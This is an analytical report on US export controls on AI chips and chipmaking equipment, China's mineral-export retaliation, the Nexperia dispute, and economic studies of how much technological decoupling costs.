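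*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence from the start of the same period. In 2007 BIS restricted exports of certain products to China if they might have a military use. It had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after consulting industry. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only those in the 18 dropped categories, and follows them until 2013.

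| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison companies |
|---|---|
| Imports of these goods from the United States | Down 89.5% |
| Imports of these goods from all countries | Down 55.4% |
| Research spending | Up 49.1% |
| Patent applications | Up 41.3% |
| Sales | Down 3.4% |

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also filed 361% more related patent applications, an increase of only 0.07 per company a year from a base of about 0.02.

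The design is good because BIS had seriously considered controlling both groups of products. But the groups were not identical, because BIS dropped products partly for having less military value or being available elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also don't know whether the extra research made companies more productive, and a patent does not prove that a factory can make the product.

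A World Bank study found nearly the opposite for companies on the Entity List. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones, using patents filed from 2006 to 2021. Listing reduced both the number and the quality of a company's patents, and the whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Other results on the Entity List are mixed:

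- Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that controls reduced innovation at first but pushed companies to spend more on research in the long run. Their data cover 2010 to 2017.
- *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports more innovation at the companies on the list, and also at their Chinese suppliers and competitors, where state-owned companies led the increase. Liu and colleagues had found that private companies drove the response to the 2007 rule.

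The studies may disagree partly because they examine different kinds of control. A company that can no longer import a component has a reason to develop one, while a company on the Entity List may also lose its American research partners. The studies agree more about Chinese suppliers. Cao and colleagues, too, found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to restricted fields, which fits the claim that controls increase effort among companies that could supply replacements for American goods.

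*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) points out that evidence on company finances is more limited. Liu and colleagues measured a fall in sales, which suggests that companies can do more research and still be worse off.

None of these studies shows what China would have achieved without controls, because they compare Chinese companies with one another. Cao and colleagues report that China's share of the world's most-cited patents was already rising steeply before the controls, from 0.2% in 1998 to about 8% in 2020. Since 2022, the controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers but denied them the best machines. Most likely, China has tried harder to replace AI chips than it otherwise would have, but has made fewer advanced ones than the same effort would have produced with free access to equipment.

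### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200

Chinese officials had several reasons to turn down chips that Chinese companies wanted. Sales of Nvidia chips take orders away from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, which need revenue and demanding customers to improve. Washington's reversals over the H20 had also made American suppliers look unreliable, and Chinese officials raised concerns about backdoors.

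American officials further strengthened China's commercial case for refusing American chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The following month, the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had found such remarks insulting and that regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

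Beijing allowed some purchases of the H200, but it reportedly made buyers keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. If Beijing were worried only about backdoors, it would have little reason to prefer that arrangement, because Chinese companies' data would still pass through the chips. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to give companies computing power while reserving the home market for Chinese chips.

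### Would selling more American chips slow Huawei down?

Supporters of H200 sales argue that the sales would take customers and money from Huawei. Opponents reply that each chip immediately adds to China's computing power. Which side is right depends on how many Chinese chips each American one displaces.

In 2026, American chip sales to China would probably displace almost no Chinese chips. Chinese designers have been short of memory and raising prices, so an H200 sold to Tencent would not leave a Huawei chip unsold. If most of the roughly 879,000 American chips that BIS approved by May were H200s, they would have added nearly as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. Even the H20, which is slower than Huawei's best chip, comes with the fast memory that Chinese companies find hardest to get.

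The displacement could grow later. Suppose Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s, and the lost business cut Huawei's output by 10% in each later year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory, so the loss would be about 100,000 a year:

500,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5 years

Huawei's lost output would take five years to equal the computing power China gained at the start. If sales halved Huawei's output, it would take one year, but that is unlikely while Chinese companies can sell every chip they make.

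The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is stronger on software. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which AI companies find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more companies can use its chips. Engineers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to put up with those faults. The effect is hard to measure, but it could last longer than the loss of a year's orders.

Beijing can also limit how much American chip sales hurt Huawei. It can approve American chips while Chinese ones are scarce and block them once Huawei has spare capacity, so Washington cannot count on sales to hold Huawei back. Industry observers in the Global Times call the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. The Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in saying so, but Beijing's purchasing policy since 2025 supports the prediction.

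### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Huawei's best chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released, so the full gap may be wider.

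A country needs only part of its computing power to train one very good model. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024 would be less than 2% of Huawei's 2026 output. Newer models need much more, but a chip shortage is still likely to first limit how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve.

There are four main explanations for the small gap, and they are compatible with one another.

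| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient methods | Tencent ran a large model on H20s, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 slowed-down chips | American companies can copy published methods |
| Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers | Z.AI's next model was late partly because American companies had made this harder | It helps a company catch up more than it helps it take the lead |
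| Rented chips | Moonshot warned that losing its computing power abroad could double the time between major models | The company has an interest in opposing the rule |
| Smuggled chips | Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of China's computing power | Nobody knows which models used them |

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), the source of Tencent's case, argues that better software and model design have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. But the H20 that Tencent used is a weakened Nvidia chip that still has fast memory. Tencent's success shows that a company can do a lot with such a chip, but it doesn't show that a company can manage without Nvidia.

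The remote-access rule will provide a partial test of why the gap is small once existing data centres need licences, from February 2027. If the main reason is that Chinese companies rent chips, those that depended on renting should fall behind Chinese rivals with large clusters at home. Better protection against distillation should slow both groups. If neither group falls further behind American companies during 2027, efficient methods will look like the better explanation, unless smuggling has grown enough to replace the rented chips.

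## How has China retaliated, and what has that done to the US controls?

China cannot yet replace the best foreign chips and machines, but it refines most of the world's supply of several metals that American and allied factories need. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of a growing number of them. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to suspend some of their newest export rules, and that truce now runs to 10 January 2027.

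### How retaliation puts a price on a rule

If China can withhold goods that are hard to replace, a new American rule costs the US more than the sales it blocks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule is worth $5 billion a year to American security, and Beijing responds by withholding a metal, which costs American factories $8 billion. Washington would do better to drop the rule. If the rule were worth $50 billion, it would make sense to keep it despite the same retaliation. The threat therefore matters most for additions to the controls. It also makes existing rules useful as concessions in negotiations.

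Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, suit this purpose well. Small amounts of some of them go into magnets that stay strong when hot, which car motors and missiles need. Carmakers cannot build the motors without them but spend little on them, so China loses little revenue by withholding them. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines 91% and makes 94% of sintered magnets, which are pressed and baked from powder.

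China also has a strong position in other minerals. It does at least 70% of the world's mining or refining for 17 of the 34 raw materials that the EU considers critical, according to *Beijing's critical raw material weapon* (Teer, 2026), a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies.

### From gallium to rare earths

Teer (2025) wrote in May that Beijing had answered each American tightening of technology controls or tariffs over the previous three years with new restrictions. The dates fit closely, although the first Chinese restriction followed a Dutch rule.

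| American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands publishes its rules on DUV machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium, from August |
| 17 October 2023: BIS announces the TPP thresholds | 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite |
| 2 December 2024: BIS widens its equipment controls | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
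| 2 April 2025: President Trump announces tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| 29 September 2025: the Affiliates Rule takes effect | 9 October 2025: rules on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths |

Gallium is used in radar and fast chargers, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and night-vision lenses. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023, exported neither that month, and then resumed sales to approved buyers.

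The December 2024 ban was stricter but covered only the United States. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), it forbids sales of any dual-use item to American military users and generally forbids sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also tightens checks on graphite. Buyers got around the ban through other countries, much as AI servers reach China through Malaysia. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply.

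Beijing may have applied the April 2025 licences to every country because, Teer suggests, Chinese leaders saw they could not hurt American arms makers much while other countries could pass the metals on. Chinese customs recorded 46 tonnes of magnet exports to the United States in May 2025, down 93% from a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan. The European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, roughly tripled within a month to $850 a kilogram, according to the price agency Argus.

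Magnet exports to the United States recovered to 353 tonnes in June, after trade talks. European companies still had trouble getting licences. MiningSee's *Xi's critical minerals offensive* cites the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, which said Beijing had approved 19 of 141 applications, or 13%, by September. Some of the others were probably pending rather than refused.

According to Teer, Beijing could keep foreign stockpiles low by licensing exports instead of stopping them, without setting off an all-out search for other suppliers. Applicants also had to reveal their factories, products and customers, which helped Chinese officials map foreign arms industries. China can use the same system in disputes unrelated to chips. In early 2026 it stopped exporting certain materials to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Japan's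 government has to allow for a similar response when it considers tighter controls on Tokyo Electron.

### A Chinese version of the American rules

In October 2025, China issued rules that for the first time claimed authority over certain foreign-made rare-earth goods, according to Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025). The rules closely follow the American method.

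| American rule | Chinese version |
|---|---|
| De minimis rule: for China, usually more than 25% controlled American content | Certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, with more than 0.1% controlled Chinese rare earths by value |
| Foreign direct product rule | Listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling |
| Affiliates Rule: companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | Subsidiaries and branches at least 50% owned by companies on Chinese lists |
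| Licences for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China | Permission for Chinese citizens and companies to support rare-earth production abroad |

CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* gives the 0.1% threshold. For a $10,000 batch of magnets made in Germany, it works out as:

$10,000 × 0.1% = $10

The batch would come under Chinese control if it contained more than $10 of Chinese rare earths, whereas the usual American limit would be $2,500. For some chipmaking equipment, however, BIS has gone further than China and set the limit at zero.

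China's commerce ministry said in its notice that it would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users and listed companies (MOFCOM, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the ministry also planned closer review of goods for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. These measures could have affected ASML, whose machines contain rare-earth magnets.

The rest of the package covered five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and superhard materials, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. Beijing also blacklisted 14 organisations, including TechInsights, the research firm that had found TSMC's die inside a Huawei processor.

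Beijing announced all this ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, but CMS traces the authority over foreign transfers to Article 49 of China's regulations on dual-use exports, which had been in force since December 2024. The American rule probably influenced the timing of the announcement more than its content.

Nobody knows how well China could enforce the most ambitious part, its controls on foreign-made goods. These were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them from 7 November, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. Chinese officials would have had to trace a few dollars' worth of metal through foreign factories. But they might not have needed to trace much, because a German magnet maker that depends on China for its next shipment has a strong reason to comply.

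### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. BIS kept adding such subsidiaries by name, but their owners could keep creating more.

Under the Affiliates Rule, Entity List restrictions automatically extend to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies own at least a 50% stake, directly or indirectly. BIS borrowed the 50% test from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

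1. A owns 35% of C and B owns 15%. Together that is 50%, so the restrictions cover C.
2. C owns 50% of D. Because the restrictions already cover C, they cover D as well.

Multiplying the stakes would give A and B only a quarter of D:

50% × 50% = 25%

BIS counts each company that reaches 50% as restricted when it looks at the next one down, rather than multiplying the percentages, so a long chain of half-owned companies does not avoid the rule. If A held 34% of C instead, the total would be 49% and neither C nor D would be covered automatically, though BIS would still treat the large minority stake as a red flag.

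A company with several listed owners faces the strictest license terms that apply to any of them. In the example, BIS reviews sales to A under a presumption of denial and sales to B case by case, so C and D face a presumption of denial. The test also widens the controls' reach abroad, because if an owner has one of the special marks on the Entity List, the matching version of the foreign direct product rule applies to its affiliates too.

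Sellers have to find out who owns their customers, which is hard when the owners are private companies that publish little. BIS can penalise sellers even for an honest mistake. It expected the rule to produce only about 245 more licence applications a year. But Applied Materials alone expected to lose $600 million in sales, which suggests that many sellers would have given up the business instead of applying.

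### The truce and its extensions

On 10 October 2025, the day after China announced its rules, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. He met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to lower tariffs and suspend the Affiliates Rule. China agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients, buy American soybeans again and suspend its October rules (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

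The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The Federal Register notice also contained the instructions for reinstating the rule, so it would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return to 10 January 2027.

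China made matching extensions to its suspensions of the October rare earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026) and of an earlier blacklist of 16 U.S. entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

| Measure | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
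| China's October 2025 rules | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 ban on dual-use sales to 16 American organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use sales to American military users | In force |
| China's April 2025 rare-earth licences | In force |

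China therefore kept the measure that had stopped car factories and suspended one it had never fully applied. The United States also suspended a rule that had been in force for only six weeks, and both governments had only recently introduced much of what they conceded.

### Nexperia and the shortage of car chips

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into cars by the hundred. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion). BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule would have automatically extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

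On 30 September 2025, a day after that rule took effect, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let it block Nexperia's decisions. It cited poor management and the risk to Europe's chip supply. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

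On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory and cut output in the United States and Canada. In late October Nexperia's Dutch managers made the split within the company worse by stopping wafer shipments to the Chinese plant in a dispute over payment.

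After the Busan meeting, China began to exempt exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November, but Nexperia remains divided. Court-appointed officials say that Wingtech and local managers now control the Chinese units, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for the loss of those units.

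The dispute has moved to Chinese and Dutch courts. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and to regain control of Nexperia. Nexperia has filed its own claim in the Netherlands, estimated at $2 billion in Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million, and let the officials look for investors. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

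If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, whether it covers Nexperia will depend on who owns the company's shares, and taking away Wingtech's votes does not change that. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. That would probably take Nexperia outside the automatic restrictions. BIS could also exempt the company by name.

A dispute involving an American listing rule stopped carmakers' factories, even though carmakers had little to do with AI chips. That gives European governments a practical reason to resist further controls, besides any objection they have to American jurisdiction.

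### Has retaliation stopped the US from tightening its controls?

There is good evidence that Beijing gained a say in some American rules. In late May 2025, during a rare earth shortage, BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China by Cadence, Synopsys and the German company Siemens. It lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a deal on minerals. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of Nvidia's H20 to the same deal. The Affiliates Rule followed in the autumn, and in May 2026 the White House presented a Chinese promise to address shortages of yttrium and other metals as an achievement of Trump's visit to Beijing. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence, reasonably concludes that Washington had to negotiate for access to minerals.

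China no longer has the halt to all new American technology restrictions that Teer described in the spring of 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access and on chip sales to five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting. Five days after the meeting, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

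The main limits on chips and equipment also survived the truce. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, but BIS kept them. BIS did open the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, but it is doubtful that China had asked for this, since Nvidia had lobbied for it and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

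Retaliation seems to have limited broad new restrictions on Chinese companies but left the core controls in place. Beijing had more reason to fight the Affiliates Rule, which would have affected subsidiaries in many industries, than the November rule, which mostly burdens data centres in other countries. It is too early to say that Beijing has accepted the November rule, because existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences and Chinese companies may not feel the full effect until after the truce expires. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the think tank CSIS whom Ganglani quotes, considers the conditions for another extension of the truce the main issue between the two governments.

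The MATCH Act would be a harder test, since a ban on servicing would affect machines that SMIC already uses. A president would also find it harder to trade away a ban written into law in exchange for minerals. Beijing might then see less reason to bargain and more reason to cut mineral supplies.

### How much new supply there is

*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* reports that the United States still imports at least 71% of its rare earths directly from China. Its main alternative is MP Materials, which mines rare earths at Mountain Pass in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the company's largest shareholder and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without such a guarantee, Chinese producers can lower prices until a new rival fails.

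Hsiao (2026) finds in *Controlled scarcity* that China has tightened its hold on the materials that matter most for weapons and high-performance motors, even as Washington pays for a second supply chain. Foreign producers also lack experience. Even MP Materials had help from a Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, when it developed its mine in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. China banned exports of some refining and magnet-making techniques in December 2023, and its suspended October rules would restrict such help further.

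The International Energy Agency expects all the supply now planned outside China to meet less than a fifth of world demand for rare-earth magnets by 2035, Global Rift reports. This slightly overstates the problem for other countries, because world demand includes China's own factories. If buyers elsewhere accounted for half of demand, supply equal to 18% of the world total would cover 36% of what they need:

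18% ÷ 50% = 36%

They would still depend on China for most of their magnets nine years from now. Arms makers need far fewer magnets than carmakers such as Ford and Honda, so the Pentagon could secure enough for its own use much sooner than the carmakers could, if the new plants can supply the right metals.

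## Are the controls splitting the world technology market, and at what cost?

The controls have largely split the market for the best AI chips, but not the wider technology trade. Chinese companies still buy foreign memory, ordinary processors and chipmaking equipment, and Western companies use Chinese AI models. Most estimates of the economic cost are for a much more complete break than the one created by the current controls.

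### How to measure a split

Economists call it fragmentation when companies in rival groups of countries, or blocs, stop sharing suppliers, factories, software and research. Each kind of sharing can decline at a different speed, and each has its own measure.

| Change | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Less trade between blocs | Each bloc's share of the other's imports | Goods that travel through third countries |
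| Duplicate production | Factories built to avoid relying on a foreign one | Growing demand, which would have needed new factories anyway |
| Incompatible software and standards | The work needed to move a program to the other bloc's chips | Rivals in the same country are often incompatible too |
| Separate research communities | Joint papers, joint patents and citations between blocs | Visa rules and the pandemic also reduced contact |

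Which countries belong to each bloc depends on how a study sorts them. *Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024) sorts countries by whether their costs of trading with the United States and China rose or fell between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter moved towards the United States, a quarter towards China and half towards neither. *Fragmentation and the future of GVCs* (Conteduca, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by political ties, such as sanctions, arms imports and votes at the United Nations. Its Western bloc produces 60% of world output, its Eastern bloc 21% and neutral countries 19%.

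### Why shared networks give some countries power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why one country can hold so much power over a market that includes companies from dozens of countries. Networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut someone off (the "chokepoint effect").

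A government with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub obey. Farrell and Newman write that the United States and its allies could make SWIFT, the bank messaging network based in Belgium, hand over data and exclude Iranian banks. The US government could also get data from American internet companies, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

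The chip controls fit this account well. Nvidia, Cadence and Applied Materials are hubs under American authority, and the foreign direct product rule extends that authority to TSMC. Washington uses the chokepoint effect when it refuses a licence. It also gains information by requiring exporters to list a data centre's remote users, as Beijing does through its rare-earth licences.

Farrell and Newman cite an older school of thought that expects such power to fade. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that gaps in a network tend to fill over time, making dependence less one-sided. Farrell and Newman also raise the "potential overuse" of these tools and how targets might respond.

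### A model of threats and escape

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn that worry into a mathematical model. Its events happen in a fixed order:

1. Every government sets policies for its own companies, such as a subsidy for a home-made product or a limit on a foreign one.
2. The dominant country threatens foreign companies with the loss of its products unless they do something costly, such as paying it or cutting ties with a rival.
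3. Each company accepts or refuses, and production takes place.

A company accepts if obeying costs it less than losing the product. The dominant country can therefore demand anything up to this limit:

largest demand = company's profit with the product − its profit without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country earns $10 billion a year using American chips. If Washington cut it off, it could earn only $6 billion with its own chips, because its chip industry is small and has had few customers. Washington can therefore demand concessions worth $4 billion, which leaves the country with the same $6 billion it would earn if cut off.

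In a simple example, a country earns $10 billion using American chips, and its government expects Washington to demand $4 billion of that. If the government bans American chips and subsidises its own industry early, that industry grows and the country earns $7 billion. This is more than the $6 billion it would keep after paying Washington, so it bans the chips and Washington collects nothing.

When many countries do this, they make one another worse off. Clayton and colleagues assume that the shared product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a payment system does. When one country leaves, the product becomes less valuable to those that remain, which gives them another reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the basic version of their model, every country leaves, and all end up poorer than if nobody had been able to make threats.

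The dominant country can do better by limiting its demands. If Washington could credibly promise never to demand more than $2 billion, the country in the example would keep $8 billion and stay, and Washington would collect $2 billion instead of nothing. Such a promise is hard to believe, because once the country depends on American chips, Washington would gain by breaking it and demanding $4 billion.

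### How using a threat can weaken it

Power in the model depends heavily on having almost the whole market. If the dominant country and its allies withdraw their products, the average price of what a buyer can still import rises by this multiple:

price multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(1 ÷ (*e* − 1))

Here *share* is the fraction of the buyer's imports that the group controls, and *e*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. Clayton and colleagues set *e* at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for other goods and services.

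Suppose an American-led group starts with 90% of a market, and each time it cuts off one buyer, the other buyers move 10 percentage points of their purchases to suppliers outside the group.

| Times the group has cut someone off | Its share | Price multiple if hard to replace (*e* = 2) | Price multiple if easy to replace (*e* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10.0 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 80% | 5.0 | 1.38 |
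| 2 | 70% | 3.3 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.15 |

For the hard-to-replace product, using the threat once halves the price multiple the group can threaten next time, even though the group still has 80% of the market. The new suppliers gain less power than the group loses, because the price would rise by only a quarter if they all withdrew their 20%. A country can therefore make itself much safer by giving a modest share of its orders to other suppliers.

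This result suggests that Huawei could weaken American leverage without matching Nvidia. A reliable 10% or 20% of the market in Malaysia or the Gulf might be enough. But until Huawei or another supplier has enough chips to export, repeated use of the threat will harm Washington less than one would expect from the table.

### Where the model fits the chip controls

Clayton and colleagues built the basic model around finance, and several of its assumptions matter when applying it to chips:

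- Only one country can make threats, whereas China can answer with rare earths.
- Governments correctly predict the threats and cannot change their own policies afterwards.
- In the basic version, all the threatened countries are alike and prices are fixed. The general version relaxes both assumptions and still finds a tendency to fragment, but not always a complete break.
- Companies can change suppliers after a cut-off, but nobody can build a new industry in time.

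The last assumption suits lithography machines very well and American engineers less well.

A larger difference is that the dominant country in the model wants obedience and prefers to keep selling. That fits Washington's dealings with the Netherlands, Malaysia or G42, which can keep their access by complying, but it fits the controls on China poorly. Huawei cannot win back access to TSMC by making a concession, because the control is meant to deny it the chips. China's effort to replace American technology is therefore mostly a response to a loss it has already suffered. The model's warning applies more to third countries, which still have a choice.

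A follow-up paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), compares threatening companies with threatening their governments. A company weighs only its own costs, so it may agree to something that harms its country more than itself. A government is harder to persuade, but it can get companies to comply that the dominant country could not reach directly. BIS targeted a company when it claimed authority over ASML's machines, while the MATCH Act would use the threat of such a claim to make the Dutch government act.

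### What a full break would cost

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021), an early study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put the losses from decoupling at around 5% of GDP for many economies. An IMF official described this as about ten times the cost of the trade war's tariffs, according to Caixin's *IMF’s Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

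Cerdeiro and colleagues simulated an almost complete end to high-technology trade between the main powers. They counted electronics, machinery and transport equipment as high technology, so their scenarios would stop trade in cars and washing machines as well as AI chips. The simulated losses came from lower trade, workers and capital moving into less productive industries, and the slower spread of knowledge.

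Smaller countries' results depended on whether they had to choose a side. The table gives the long-run change in output from the movement of workers and capital alone. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | China | United States | South Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China break; others trade with both | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| US and China break; others pick a side | −1.4% | −0.7% | −2.0% | −1.5% |
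| OECD and China break; others trade with both | −2.8% | −0.3% | −2.9% | +4.4% |
| OECD and China break; others pick a side | −3.9% | −0.3% | −3.0% | −0.5% |

Malaysia could gain a great deal by selling to both sides and could lose if it had to choose between them, which helps explain why its government has accepted American chip rules without turning away Chinese investors. In the last two scenarios, South Korea has already lost its high-technology trade with China because it belongs to the OECD.

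The knowledge estimate is the least certain part. Cerdeiro and colleagues calculated that research in other leading countries added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 2000 and 2013. They then assumed that none of this research would pass between the separated powers for eight years. The present situation is very different, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and American engineers read them.

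In a 2022 study for the World Trade Organization, Góes and Bekkers gave even more weight to the spread of ideas. They modelled a world split into an Eastern and a Western bloc, with higher barriers between them, and estimated losses of up to 15% in some regions. Poorer regions lost most because they learned less from richer ones. When the model left out the spread of ideas, the estimated losses were much smaller. They argue that standard trade models omit this damage because those models hold each country's technology fixed.

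A recent Banque de France paper, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026), gives smaller numbers. It models how goods pass between 44 industries around the world. In the model, raising the cost of all trade between a Western and an Eastern bloc by 20% cuts that trade by almost two-thirds.

| Estimate | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2021 | High-technology trade between the main powers nearly ends, and knowledge stops spreading between them | Losses of around 5% of GDP for many economies |
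| WTO, 2022 | Barriers rise on all trade between two blocs, and ideas spread more slowly | Losses of up to 15% of welfare in some regions |
| Banque de France, 2026 | Trade between blocs costs 20% more | World −0.5%, West −0.5%, East −1.1%, neutral countries +0.1% |
| Banque de France, 2026 | All trade between the blocs ends | World consumption −0.8% |

Serfaty and Stumpner model a world that has already adjusted, with no unemployment and no effect on invention. Their estimates therefore leave out the disruption of the first years and any slowdown in invention, which Góes and Bekkers consider the most important loss. If research suffers badly, their 0.8% estimate would be too low. They also find that neutral countries gain, which gives bloc members a reason to become neutral.

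### How much narrower the real controls are

None of these scenarios resembles a limit on chips above a certain speed. Conteduca and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy and the European Central Bank, came closer by modelling a trade ban between the blocs that covered only goods governments might use as weapons against each other. They found larger losses for the East than for the West, and gains for neutral countries. In 2018 the West bought 59% of the East's exports, while the East bought only 15% of the West's.

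But their list of goods is also very broad. It includes oil, cars, solar panels and many chemicals, and covers about two-thirds of world trade in goods. Conteduca and colleagues call it an upper bound. The part that passes between the two blocs is about 13% of world goods trade. Their figures put that total at roughly $13.9 trillion, which gives:

$13.9 trillion × 13% ≈ $1.8 trillion

For comparison, China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, using ITIF's figures, and $49.6 billion of chipmaking equipment. Even if the controls had stopped all of it, including what Chinese companies supplied themselves, the total would have been about a ninth of the trade in that scenario:

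($151 billion + $49.6 billion) ÷ $1.8 trillion ≈ 11%

The figures are from different years, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. The controls cover a small part of those purchases. Their economic cost today is probably well below any estimate for full decoupling, though trade value alone doesn't fully measure that cost, as the shortage of Nexperia's cheap chips showed.

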